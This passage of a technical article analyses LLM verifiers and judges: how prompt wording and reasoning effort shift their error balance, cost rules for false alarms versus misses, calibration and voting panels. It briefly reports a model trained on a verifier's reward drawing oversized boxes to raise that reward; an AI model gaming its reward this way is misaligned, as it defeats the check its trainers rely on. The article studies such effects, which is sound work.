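| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 22 | 9 | 56 |

The first three models made fewer errors of one kind and more of the other, as we would expect if the prompt moved their threshold for rejecting an answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash caught a few more wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra rejected many more correct answers and caught no more wrong ones. By these labels, the longest prompt made both models worse, but 80 of their 110 wrong rejections under it were of near-unanimous answers, where the labels are least reliable.

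Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose leniency didn't fall from the shortest prompt to the longest. Leniency also depended more on the model than on the prompt. Averaged over the three prompts, wrong acceptances ranged from 41% of errors for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Vaugrante and Hagendorff note that Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured the answers it judged because they came from another Google model. Lu and colleagues also found that models tend to favour answers from their own family.

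The study recommends minimal prompts because detail adds little accuracy. That advice suits users who consider missed divergences and false alarms equally bad. A team that filters answers before publishing them might accept 150 extra rejections to stop 81 wrong answers.

A more detailed prompt did help with a more subjective task in the same study, in which judges rated the toxicity of sentences on a seven-point scale. Their average ratings differed from the human averages by 0.21 points with the shortest prompt and 0.12 with the longest. Examples and descriptions of each point on the scale probably helped the models use the scale as people do, and a judge that is given the correct answer needs less of that help.

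### Reasoning effort

Users can set how much private reasoning current models do before answering, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that more reasoning did not improve verdicts. Judges were right 96.5% of the time at the default, medium effort and 96.4% of the time at low effort. Each group gave 18,000 verdicts and wrongly accepted about 431 answers. The medium-effort judges wrongly rejected 192 answers, and the low-effort judges wrongly rejected 213.

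Switching only the effort setting still changed 2.0% of verdicts, and switching only the prompt changed 2.5%. The changes from effort mostly cancelled out, as they would if they came from chance variation between runs. The changes from the prompt went mainly in one direction. Between the shortest prompt and the longest, 2.5% of verdicts moved from "true" to "false" and 0.6% moved from "false" to "true". The number of changed verdicts is therefore a poor measure of bias unless the changes are also counted by direction.

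The null result is limited because the study compared only low and medium effort and never switched reasoning off. The judges also had the correct answer, so most items needed little thought. Naik and colleagues gave their verifiers only a problem and a proof, and found that more effort made verdicts more consistent from run to run but not clearly more accurate. The best balanced accuracy of any model, 87.7%, came from Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low setting. Low effort looks like a reasonable default for checking answers against a key. Without a key, a team should test both settings on its own items, because the effect on a single model can be larger than the average. With Qwen 3.8 27B, low effort cut wrong acceptances from 38 to 28 but raised wrong rejections from 11 to 28.

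### Early calibration of prompted classifiers

Researchers found the same kind of bias around 2021, when a prompted classifier was usually a model such as GPT-3 choosing the more probable of two label words. Its choice depended on which label was more common among the examples in the prompt and which label came last. One remedy was to measure the bias by running the prompt with a blank item, such as "N/A". If "divergent" got a probability of 0.7 on the blank item, the researchers would reweight the probabilities for all items so that each label got 0.5 on the blank one.

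Reweighting shifts the threshold by a fixed amount without changing the ranking of the items, so it can correct a bias but can't improve discrimination. It also assumes that a blank item is as doubtful as a borderline real one, which may not be true, and it needs a meaningful probability for the label. When a model reasons at length, the reasoning has usually settled the label before the model writes it, so that probability is often close to 0 or 1. Labelled items are a better guide for setting the threshold, and a team that has built a reference set already has them.

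### The three-prompt test

A team can measure how far the wording moves its verifier by running three versions of one prompt on the same labelled items.

1. **Write a baseline version.** The criteria should not overlap, and each example should follow from them. In the R2R prompt, for instance, the first example would need a different label or a sentence that adds nothing.
2. **Change one sentence to make the other two.** The inclusive version adds "If you are unsure, output 1", and the restrictive version adds "If you are unsure, output 0". Everything else stays the same, including the examples, so that any change in the results comes from the rule for doubtful pairs.
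3. **Run all three on the same items, and run the baseline twice.** Chance alone can change many labels. Qwen3.5-35B, one of the small models in the proof study, gave the same verdict three times running on only 76.8% of the proofs in one dataset.
4. **Plot the operating points.** The false-alarm rate goes along the horizontal axis and recall up the vertical one.

If the prompts differ only in leaning, their points lie on one rising curve. Under the equal-spread model, this curve is

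z(R) = d′ + z(F)

A point above the curve has a higher recall than the verifier could reach at that false-alarm rate by moving its threshold, so the new wording has improved discrimination. A point below the curve means that the wording has made discrimination worse. The table adds a restrictive version and two later prompts to the invented verifier used earlier:

| Version | False-alarm rate | Recall | d′ | c | Position |
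|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | 0.05 | 0.68 | 2.11 | +0.59 | On the curve |
| Baseline | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.12 | +0.22 | On the curve |
| Inclusive | 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.12 | −0.22 | On the curve |
| Baseline with clearer criteria | 0.10 | 0.88 | 2.46 | +0.05 | Above it |
| Baseline with a long checklist | 0.20 | 0.84 | 1.84 | −0.08 | Below it |

Recall alone is a poor basis for choosing a prompt. The checklist version catches 84% of divergences, compared with 80% for the baseline, but the inclusive version catches 90% with the same level of false alarms and needed one extra sentence.

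The three versions can also check the equal-spread assumption, which often fails. Plotted as z(R) against z(F), their points should lie near a straight line, whose slope is

slope = [z(R) inclusive − z(R) restrictive] / [z(F) inclusive − z(F) restrictive]

In the example, this is about 1. If a real verifier gives 0.6, the team should compare later prompts with that measured line instead.

If one version of the prompt has higher recall and no more false alarms than another, it is better on those items, whatever the spreads, and the team doesn't need a curve to tell. If both rates are higher, the team can draw a straight line between the points for two prompts it has already measured. Choosing at random between those two prompts for each item can give any point on that line, so a new prompt that falls below it is not worth using.

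Sampling error can easily make a point appear off the curve. With 200 divergent and 200 neutral items, each d′ in the table has a standard error of about 0.16. The clearer criteria raise d′ by 0.33, which is about 1.5 standard errors of the difference if the two versions' errors are independent. Counting the items whose labels changed between versions, as in the two-set test, is more sensitive. If the new version catches 22 divergences that the baseline missed and misses 6 that the baseline caught, recall has risen by 8 points, with a standard error of 2.6 points.

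The mix of items also affects what the test can detect. In the study of 60 designs, 429 of the 600 answers got the same verdict from every design, so they showed no effect of the prompt. A reference set of only clear cases may likewise put all three prompt versions at the same point on the plot. Adding contested pairs shows the effect of the wording, but they need a separate plot.

If the three points stay together even on contested pairs, the rule is not affecting the model's answers. The model may not detect when it is uncertain, in which case "if you are unsure" has no effect. More concrete wording might work better, such as "output 1 if one sentence contains a number, method or claim that the other lacks". That also changes the criterion, so the team should check that the new wording still describes what its annotators labelled.

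A team that tries many prompts will tend to pick one that scored well on the test items partly by luck. Naik and colleagues refined their prompts on 200 proofs and then chose among the best on 400 others. A smaller team can split its reference set by question or document, tune the prompt on one part and report rates from the other. Each new model also needs its own three-prompt test, because the same wording can affect one model more than another. DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss 120b, for example, responded very differently to the same long prompt.

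## Deciding how many false alarms a caught divergence is worth

The three-prompt test gives a team several operating points for one model. The points with higher recall usually have more false alarms, so to choose among them the team must decide how bad a missed divergence is compared with a false alarm.

In R2R, a missed divergence keeps the small model's token, and the answer may then depart from the large model's reasoning. A false alarm only adds computation, as Fu and colleagues note, because it calls the large model for a token that the small model could have written.

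### The cost rule

Suppose a pair has probability p of being divergent. Passing it costs p × C_miss on average, where C_miss is the cost of a missed divergence. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

Each cost is the extra cost compared with the right decision for that pair. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, covers such decisions and shows how to avoid cost tables that make no economic sense. In R2R, it would be easy to forget that a correct flag also needs a call to the large model, which a miss avoids.

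Fu and colleagues measure compute by the number of parameters used per token. One call to the large model uses 32 billion, and their full system averages 5.5 billion per token on AIME questions. If a missed divergence made an answer 100 tokens longer on average (an invented figure), the extra tokens would use 550 billion. Subtracting the 32 billion saved by not calling the large model gives C_miss = 518 billion. A false alarm wastes one call, so C_FA = 32 billion. The system should then call the large model whenever the chance of a divergence is above 32/550, or about 6%. On these figures, one caught divergence is worth about 16 false alarms, without counting the harm from wrong answers.

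Missed divergences may lengthen answers. The finished system failed on 27 of 60 AIME questions from 2024 and 2025, and in 25 of those cases it had not completed its answer within 32,000 tokens. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a kind of repetitive reasoning absent from the router's training data, but they did not trace the repetition to particular misses.

A verifier that answers only yes or no gives no probability to compare with the threshold, but its error rates imply one. Under the equal-spread model, the odds that a pair exactly at the verifier's threshold is divergent are

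b/(1 − b) × e^(d′c)

Setting these odds equal to C_FA/C_miss gives the best criterion for a given pair of costs:

c = ln[(1 − b)C_FA / (bC_miss)] / d′

On the students' pairs, with majority labels, the 72B and 7B verifiers both work at thresholds that suit a setting where a miss is as bad as about four false alarms. For the 3B verifier, the figure is about 2.6. If a miss were as bad as 16 false alarms, all three would flag too few differences. The 72B verifier's best operating point would then have a recall of 0.97 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40, and its errors, weighted this way, would total 43% less than those from flagging every difference without a verifier. The 3B verifier would need a false-alarm rate of 0.77 and would reduce the total by only about 10%, so a verifier this weak is hardly worth running when misses matter that much.

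### Uses where false alarms cost more

Code review can reverse these priorities. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that OpenAI trained to comment on proposed changes to software. They accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a positive expected value, which they write as the following sum, with shorter symbols here:

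pS − V − (1 − p)D

S is the saving from a real bug found, V the cost of having a person check the comment, and D the further damage from a false alarm. This is positive when

p > (V + D) / (S + D)

which is the cost rule again, with C_FA = V + D and C_miss = S − V. If a real finding saves an hour, checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage to the developer's trust, the reviewer should comment only when it is at least 37.5% likely to be right. That is more than six times the threshold in the R2R example.

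At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is a rough guide to precision, since an author can ignore a sound comment or make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken one. The figure also covers comments well above the threshold, so it can't be used to locate the threshold.

The same team wants the opposite balance when it trains models to write code. Automatic checks then score the model's attempts, and no developer reads the false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues are willing to accept oversensitive checks to catch more mistakes. But a model that learns to satisfy an oversensitive check may start writing overly cautious code, so C_FA should include the effect on training.

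Developers can use written guidelines to set how much the deployed reviewer reports, from only critical and certain faults to "as many findings as possible". The best guideline depends on the project. A typo in a comment may not be worth mentioning in a private research notebook, whereas a missed fault in a payment system could be very expensive.

### What happened to the answers

Fu and colleagues tested whether their verifiers' errors affected final answers, using AIME 2024 questions with a limit of 8,000 tokens. When the small and large models chose different tokens, the small model's token was used unless the verifier labeled the difference divergent. The average parameter counts exclude the verifier.

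| System | Correct answers | Average parameters per token |
|---|---|---|
| 32B model alone | 17 | 32B |
| Mixed, with the 72B verifier | 16 | 2.3B |
| Mixed, with the 7B verifier | 12 | 2.5B |
| Mixed, with the 3B verifier | 11 | 2.2B |
| Distilled 7B model alone | 8 | 7B |
| 1.5B model alone | 2 | 1.5B |

The parameter counts are consistent with the error rates from the students' pairs. The 7B verifier flagged the largest share of those pairs (39%, compared with 35% for the 72B and 34% for the 3B), and it also sent the most tokens to the large model here.

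The comparison between 17 and 16 slightly favours the 32B model, because the 17 questions were ones it had solved. Even a harmless change of wording can alter the rest of a long answer, and on questions chosen this way, random variation could only lower the mixed system's score.

How much the other gaps mean depends on which questions each system solved. If all the counts refer to the same 17 questions, the evidence that the 72B verifier is better than the 7B is strongest if it solved every question the 7B solved, plus four more. Two equally good verifiers would split four questions that unevenly one time in eight. In the best case for the 72B over the 3B, it solved every question the 3B solved, plus five more, and equally good verifiers would produce that uneven a split one time in 16. The 7B solved one more question than the 3B, which is no evidence of a difference.

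The larger gaps are less likely to be due to chance. The mixed system solved 11 questions with the 3B verifier, while the 1.5B model alone solved two. Whichever questions each one solved, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The same is true of the gap between the 16 questions solved with the 72B verifier and the eight solved by the distilled 7B model. So even poor labels helped a great deal, and the best labels let a mixed system outperform a medium-sized model while using far fewer parameters per token.

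#### Why the 7B and 3B verifiers finished so close

The three verifiers rank in the same order by score as by recall, but the gaps in score aren't proportional to the gaps in recall. The 72B verifier gained four answers over the 7B with recall only 0.03 higher, while the 7B gained one answer over the 3B with recall 0.16 higher. If false alarms only add computation, precision can't explain the 72B's four-answer gain.

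A simple model suggests that chance can. Suppose every missed divergence has the same small probability of spoiling an answer. If a verifier misses a share m of the divergences, the number of correct answers should be about

17 × s^m

where s is the share of answers that would survive if the verifier missed everything. Fitting this to the 3B verifier's 11 answers, with m = 0.31, gives s = 0.25. The other rows then follow from their recalls.

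| Verifier | Share of divergences missed | Correct answers expected | Correct answers observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72B | 0.12 | 14.4 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.15 | 13.8 | 12 |
| 3B | 0.31 | 11 (fitted) | 11 |
| None (1.5B model alone) | 1.00 | 4.2 | 2 |

Each count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.5 to 1.8, so none of the observed results is far from its expected value. By this estimate, the 72B and 7B verifiers protect answers almost equally well, and chance made the 72B's result somewhat better or the 7B's somewhat worse.

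Other explanations are possible. The 7B verifier may miss fewer divergences than the 3B verifier, but the ones it misses may do more damage. A response can also recover from a miss, because the verifier checks every later difference and the large model may correct the error when it next takes over. Some answers may have failed only because a detour used up the rest of the 8,000-token limit. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to record which divergences each verifier missed and what happened after each miss.

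The comparison would need more questions in any case. If two verifiers disagreed on a quarter of the questions and their true success rates differed by one answer in 17, it would take nearly 300 questions to separate those rates by two standard errors.

### When false alarms use up a budget

When the number of large-model calls is fixed, each false alarm also uses a call on a neutral difference when that call could have corrected a divergence. The finished R2R system has this kind of limit. It replaces the verifier with a small trained router, and Fu and colleagues set the router's threshold to meet a target for average parameters.

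They tested this by training a second router to call the large model at every difference, whether neutral or divergent, then adjusting its threshold so that it used the large model about as often as the original router. A verifier whose prompt was so inclusive that it flagged every difference would give a router the same training.

| Router trained to correct | AIME accuracy | Divergences caught | Tokens from the large model | Average answer length |
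|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergences only | 55% | 95% | 12.4% | 18,400 tokens |
| Every difference | 40% | 88% | 13.1% | 21,000 tokens |

The second router made slightly more calls but missed more than twice as many divergences. Correct answers fell from 33 to 24 out of 60. That drop exceeds two standard errors if the routers disagreed on no more than about 20 questions, but Fu and colleagues do not report how often they disagreed. The recall figures come from separate validation data and use the 72B verifier's labels as the truth.

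We can roughly check the invented figure of 100 tokens per miss against the answer lengths. If 2.8% of tokens are divergent, as in the mathematical part of the training data, an answer of 18,400 tokens contains about 515 divergences. The second router would miss about 36 more of these than the first, and its answers were 2,600 tokens longer, or about 70 tokens per extra miss. The routers differ in other ways, so the true effect of a miss could be quite different, but 100 tokens is a plausible size.

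The better router still raises many false alarms. With the same 2.8%, it would call the large model on 2.7% of tokens because they diverge and on another 9.7% unnecessarily, which is between three and four false alarms for every divergence caught. Many of these false alarms fall on tokens where the two models would have agreed, because the router has to decide before the large model's choice is available. The ratio is an average over all the router's calls, and it must be higher for the least certain ones, which are the calls the cost rule concerns.

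In a system like R2R, a team with no fixed budget can therefore use an inclusive verifier, but precision matters more if the team trains a router on the labels and then limits its calls.

### Better verifiers without proportional gains

*RemoteZero* offers another comparison between a verifier's quality and the results of the system that uses it. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find places in aerial images that meet a described need, such as a landing site for an emergency evacuation. The model proposes a region, and a verifier judges whether that part of the image fits the request. The verifier's confidence is the training reward, so nobody has to mark the correct regions by hand.

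The same 8B model was trained with five verifiers. Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the proposed region overlapped enough with the correct one.

| Verifier | Verifier score | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.3 | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7 | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.2 | 65.1% |
| RemoteReasoner | 65.5 | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 63.3 | 62.9% |

The verifier with the lowest score produced the least accurate model, but the one with the highest score did not produce the most accurate. Among the other four, accuracy varied by less than a point and was only loosely related to the score. The table gives one result per verifier, and differences that small could come from chance in training. Yao and colleagues chose the 8B verifier as their default because the larger ones cost much more to run for little gain.

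The mismatch is partly due to the score itself, which is the average probability of "yes" when the verifier sees a correct region. A verifier that approved everything would get 100. The score doesn't measure how often a verifier approves wrong regions, and training needs wrong regions to get lower rewards than correct ones. In a separate test that included wrong regions, the average "yes" probability was 86% for correct regions, 35% for regions shifted away from the target and 9% for regions with no target. If the paper had reported all three figures for each of the five verifiers, they might have predicted the results of training better than the score did.

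Changes elsewhere in the system also had larger effects. A penalty for proposing very large regions raised accuracy from 65.9% to 71.3%, because the verifier's reward alone had encouraged the model to draw its boxes too big. That gain of 5.4 points is more than twice the range across the five verifiers, so a simple rule against a known mistake can improve accuracy more than a better verifier does.

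### What a biased prompt could gain

An inclusive prompt might let a small verifier match a large one's recall. If the prompt changed the verifier's leaning but not its discrimination, the students' pairs allow an estimate of how many false alarms this would add. Nobody has run the experiment, so the estimate below uses the published rates under majority truth.

The target is the 72B verifier's recall of 0.88. For the 3B verifier, the calculation has four steps:

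1. **Keep d′ fixed.** The 3B verifier has d′ = 1.24, from its recall of 0.69 and false-alarm rate of 0.23.
2. **Find the new false-alarm rate.** Since d′ = z(R) − z(F), the new z(F) is z(0.88) − 1.24, or 1.175 − 1.243 = −0.068 with another decimal place. The share of a normal curve below −0.068 is 0.473.
3. **Add up the flags.** With a base rate of 0.248, caught divergences make up 0.248 × 0.88 = 0.218 of all pairs. False alarms make up 0.752 × 0.473 = 0.356. The verifier therefore flags 0.574, or 57%.
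4. **Divide to get precision.** This is 0.218/0.574, or 0.38.

For the 7B verifier, z(F) is 1.175 − 1.747 = −0.572, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.284. It flags 0.218 + 0.752 × 0.284 = 0.432 of the pairs, with a precision of 0.51. The 72B verifier needs no adjustment.

| Verifier at a recall of 0.88 | False-alarm rate | Share of pairs flagged | Precision | False alarms per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
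| 72B, as measured | 0.18 | 35% | 0.62 | 134 |
| 7B, with a biased prompt | 0.28 | 43% | 0.51 | 213 |
| 3B, with a biased prompt | 0.47 | 57% | 0.38 | 356 |

All three verifiers catch 218 of the 248 divergences in 1,000 pairs, but the 3B verifier raises more than two and a half times as many false alarms as the 72B. With the original prompt, the 3B verifier caught 171 divergences and raised 171 false alarms. The biased prompt would catch 47 more divergences but raise 185 more false alarms, or about four for each additional divergence caught.

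The number of false alarms added per extra divergence caught rises with recall, which the average doesn't show. By the formula for the odds at the threshold, the last divergences caught in reaching a recall of 0.88 add about six false alarms each. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, raising recall to 0.88 is worthwhile overall, but stopping at a lower recall would be better.

The total penalty for each option depends on the same ratio. In the table, each false alarm counts as 1, and the totals include both kinds of error over 1,000 pairs but not the cost of running the verifier.

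| Verifier | A miss costs 2 | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original prompt | 325 | 940 | 4,015 |
| 3B, biased prompt | 415 | 653 | 1,844 |
| 7B, original prompt | 254 | 552 | 2,040 |
| 7B, biased prompt | 273 | 511 | 1,701 |
| 72B, original prompt | 193 | 431 | 1,622 |

When a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, the biased prompt makes both small verifiers worse. When a miss is ten times as bad, the biased prompt helps both, though the 3B with the biased prompt still does worse than the 7B with the original one. Those two perform equally well when a miss is as bad as about 24 false alarms. The 72B verifier has the lowest weighted error in every column, but by the last column its lead over the 7B with the biased prompt is under 5%, and the expense of running it could easily outweigh that.

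In R2R itself, the extra flags would add fairly little computation if the verifier routed tokens directly. About 6.8% of tokens in the mathematical training data differed between the two models. Flagging 57% of those instead of 35% would send another 1.5% of all tokens to the large model and raise the average from about 2.3 to 2.8 billion parameters per token. Using the biased labels to train a router with a fixed budget would be riskier, because they would train it to use more of its calls on neutral differences.

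### What would break the calculation

The equal-spread assumption matters most for the 3B verifier, because its threshold has the furthest to move. If z(R) rose by only 0.6 for each unit of z(F), a slope within the range Cacioli found for small models on another task, the 3B verifier would reach a recall of 0.88 only at a false-alarm rate of 0.65. It would then flag 71% of pairs at a precision of 0.31, not much better than the 0.25 from flagging every pair. The 7B verifier would flag 46% of pairs, up from 43% under equal spread.

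The prompt may also change discrimination. An instruction to flag doubtful pairs could lead a small model to give trivial differences more weight than real ones and so perform worse than the table predicts.

Prompt wording also gives only coarse control over recall. The calculation assumes that some wording gives a recall of exactly 0.88, but one instruction might have no effect on a real 3B model and a slightly stronger one might make it flag nearly everything.

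Even if the model responds as assumed, the starting rates are uncertain. If the pairs were independent, sampling error in d′ alone would put the share of pairs the 3B verifier flags between 52% and 62%. The pairs come from only six questions, so the true range is wider.

Finally, the cost table treats all misses as equally serious. The first additional divergences a biased prompt catches are those the model came close to flagging without it. If those are mostly small changes of emphasis, catching them prevents less harm than catching the average miss would, and the prompt is worth less than the table suggests. A team can check this by reading the divergences that only the inclusive version of its prompt caught and estimating how much harm each would have done if missed.

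## Using scores and several verifiers to move the balance

A team can set a threshold on the probability the model gives each label, or combine the labels of several verifiers, instead of rewording the prompt.

### Setting a threshold on a score

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, turn the probabilities of the two verdicts into a score by dividing one by their sum. For the R2R verifier, which outputs 1 for divergent and 0 for neutral, this would be

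score = q(1) / (q(1) + q(0))

where q is the probability of each token at the position of the label. If "1" has a probability of 0.24 and "0" has 0.56, the score is 0.30. The model would normally output 0, but a team that set its threshold at 0.25 would flag the pair.

One run over the reference set gives a score for every pair. The team can then work out recall and the false-alarm rate at each possible threshold, choose a threshold, and check it on other pairs. Choosing a threshold for a very low false-alarm rate requires many neutral pairs, because with 200 of them a rate of 1% depends on the two that score highest.

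Tuning the threshold helps only if the scores separate the two classes. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) compared the usual threshold of 0.5 with one tuned on training data. For detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules, tuning raised the threshold to 0.85 and increased F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.717 to 0.833. For telling void contract clauses from valid ones, 0.5 was already the best threshold, and F1 stayed low because their scores overlapped too much.

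The score must also come from the right token. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied judges that choose the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Reading a verdict from the first token anyway mostly picked whichever response came first. Across all the judges, 89.7% of these forced verdicts flipped when the responses swapped places. Accuracy changed by less than a point in seven of ten conditions, so an accuracy check could easily miss the problem. Counting how often the first token is a valid label would reveal it without human labels.

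### Checking and repairing calibration

Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the pairs with a score of 0.8 diverge. The cost rule needs calibrated scores, because a raw score of 0.06 may not mean a 6% chance of divergence. Choosing a threshold directly from measured error rates doesn't require calibrated scores.

The usual check sorts items into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the observed frequency. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) did this for 490 pairs of responses, using the probability that response A was better as the score. It compared token probabilities with probabilities the judge wrote out when prompted.

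| Score range | Average token probability | A was better | Average stated probability | A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.03 | 31% | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.29 | 41% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.43 | 53% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 36% | 0.69 | 46% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.98 | 61% | 0.88 | 76% |

When the token probabilities implied near certainty that A was better, A was better only 61% of the time. Across the middle bins, the share of pairs in which A was better also does not rise steadily with the implied probability, though some of these bins may hold few pairs.

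Platt scaling repairs calibration by fitting two numbers, A and B, on labelled items:

new log-odds = A × old log-odds + B

The log-odds of a score s are ln(s/(1 − s)). Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with B fixed at 0, so it can make scores more or less extreme but can't move one from above 0.5 to below it. This limit matters for a small model that is nearly always confident and often wrong. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average gap of 0.687 between Gemma3-1B's stated confidence and its accuracy on one test. Temperature scaling cut the gap to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030.

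Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It is more flexible, but it gives many items the same score, and in that study it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that it also overfits when the scores take only a few values, and recommends Platt scaling when labelled data are scarce.

These repairs, like the reweighting of early prompted classifiers, can correct a verifier's bias but not improve its discrimination. In *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), the median rank correlation between judges and humans was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

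Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a score of 0.80 is calibrated on a set in which half the pairs diverge, so the odds of divergence at that score are 4 to 1. If only 10% of pairs diverge in use, and the scores for diverging and non-diverging pairs are each distributed as before, the odds fall by a factor of nine to 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. A team that uses its verifier where divergences are rarer should make this correction before applying the cost rule.

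### When the scores bunch near 0 and 1

Adjusting the threshold helps little if nearly every score is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the 80 caught divergences and 90 false alarms in the invented example all score above 0.99. Removing false alarms then means separating scores of 0.995 from 0.998, and such small differences may be a poor guide to which pairs diverge. A team that wants higher recall has the same problem with scores near 0, where the missed divergences are mixed in with hundreds of neutral pairs.

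Written reasoning tends to cause this bunching. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B to detect unsafe text, with and without reasoning before the label. With reasoning, its average recall at the usual threshold was 76.9% and its false-alarm rate was 15.3%. Raising the threshold to hold false alarms to 1% cut recall to 13.8%, whereas the equal-spread model predicts about 29%. The version without reasoning had a recall of 40.0% at the same false-alarm rate, although it was less accurate overall.

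Chegini and colleagues traced the problem by stopping the reasoning at each token and reading the score. In one example, the estimated probability that a harmless input was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) also found that the label only copies a decision already made in the reasoning.

Because the R2R prompt puts the label first, its scores should be easier to threshold. Chegini and colleagues also found that combining the scores from runs with and without reasoning kept most of the advantages of both.

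Asking the model for a probability helps less than the table above suggests. On several of Chegini and colleagues' datasets, stated confidence had zero recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. This is probably because models give only a few round numbers, which can be reasonably calibrated on average but leave large groups of items tied at the top score.

### Choosing which score to use

AUROC is a common way to compare scores without choosing a threshold. For a verifier, it is the chance that a random divergent item scores higher than a random neutral one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gulati and Wunder prove that, at a given base rate, AUROC depends only on recall averaged over all review budgets, from 0% to 100% of items. For a team that can check 5% of items, the relevant measure is recall at that budget.

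They compared the verdict score with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. For one model on school mathematics problems, the difference in AUROC was too small to confirm, but the probe found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors when only 5% of answers could be reviewed. It found more errors at that limit in all six tests. But the probe needed labelled answers and access to the model's internals, and it did worse when they used it on a different dataset and setup.

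Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a score that needs no training. Their verifier reads the question and another model's answer, and the score is its perplexity on the answer:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the answer's tokens)

High perplexity means the verifier would have been unlikely to write that answer, which may be a sign that the answer is wrong. The study compared perplexity with the probability that the verifier would say "Yes" when asked directly whether the answer was correct. The verifiers had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives average AUROC for pairs of models in which the verifier's accuracy was more than five points above the generator's.

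| Signal | General knowledge (multiple choice) | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without one | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Verifier answers too, and the answers are compared | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

On the knowledge questions, the direct question was barely better than guessing. No choice of threshold could have fixed this, because AUROC already measures performance across all thresholds. Perplexity was clearly more informative on these questions.

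The result for mathematics is less certain because the paper gives two different averages for the direct question on the same eight pairs of models, 0.625 in one table and 0.463 in another. The averages for perplexity agree between the tables. Perplexity may therefore be much better than the direct question or only slightly better. Having the verifier solve the problem itself was far better than either, but it takes more computation because the verifier has to write an answer.

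Perplexity would probably be a poor way to score divergences between two sentences. Gorbett and Jana note that it can penalise a correct answer for unfamiliar wording. Every pair in R2R contains a token that the small model chose and the large one did not, so perplexity would often be high even for the neutral pairs.

### The arithmetic of voting

A team without access to probabilities can still move the balance by running several verifiers and choosing how many must flag a pair. If k verifiers err independently, each with recall R, at least one flags a divergence with probability 1 − (1 − R)^k, and all of them flag it with probability R^k. A majority of three flags it with probability 3R² − 2R³. Replacing R with each verifier's false-alarm rate, F, in these formulas gives the combined false-alarm rate.

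The table applies them to three verifiers, each with the 3B model's recall of 0.69 and false-alarm rate of 0.23 on the students' pairs, at a base rate of 24.8%. The figures are calculated, since nobody has run such a panel on those pairs.

| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1.24 | +0.13 |
| Flag on any vote | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.79 | −0.99 |
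| Flag on a majority | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 1.86 | +0.19 |
| Flag only if unanimous | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.82 | +1.35 |

The voting rule sets the balance between missed divergences and false alarms, much as a threshold does. Using a panel would also improve discrimination, which moving a threshold does not do. With a majority vote, three 3B verifiers would have a slightly higher d′ than the 7B model's 1.75.

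Under unanimity, a pair that the first verifier passes needs no further votes, so at these rates the rule would take about 1.5 runs per pair instead of three. If any single vote is enough to flag a pair, voting can stop at the first flag, which would take about 2.1 runs per pair.

Running one model several times gives some of the same benefit by averaging out chance variation. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) combined up to eight scorings from each of three judges of different sizes. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.5% for the largest judge and from 52.3% to 71.4% for the smallest. The middle-sized judge reached 73.0% with two scorings, more than the largest reached with one. The largest judge's second scoring added 5.6 points and its eighth only 0.1, because repetition can't remove a mistake the model makes every time.

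### Errors that verifiers share

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

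Kohli summarises the overlap as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

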